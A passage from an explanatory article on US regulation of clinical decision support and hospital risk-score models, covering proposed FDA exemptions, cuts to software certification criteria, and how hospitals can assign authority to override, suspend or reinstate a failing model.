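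The hospital association also asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision support tools, some of which US law already excludes from the definition of a medical device. With a broad exemption, monitoring through the FDA could miss many of the risk scores in hospital record software. According to ECRI, a separate federal proposal would remove more than half of the certification criteria for that software, including requirements on decision support.

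Some models have no vendor because academic hospitals build them for their own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for these models. He argues that the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

A hospital needs to decide who can stop a failing model before it introduces the tool, as Schabacker advises buyers to do. Health Data Management separates this into three decisions: overriding the model for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. The clinician at the bedside has to make the first, because there may be no time to ask anyone else. A named person on duty could make the second, with a simpler score such as NEWS ready to replace the model. The third requires evidence that the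 fault is gone, which may have to come from both the vendor and the hospital's own records.
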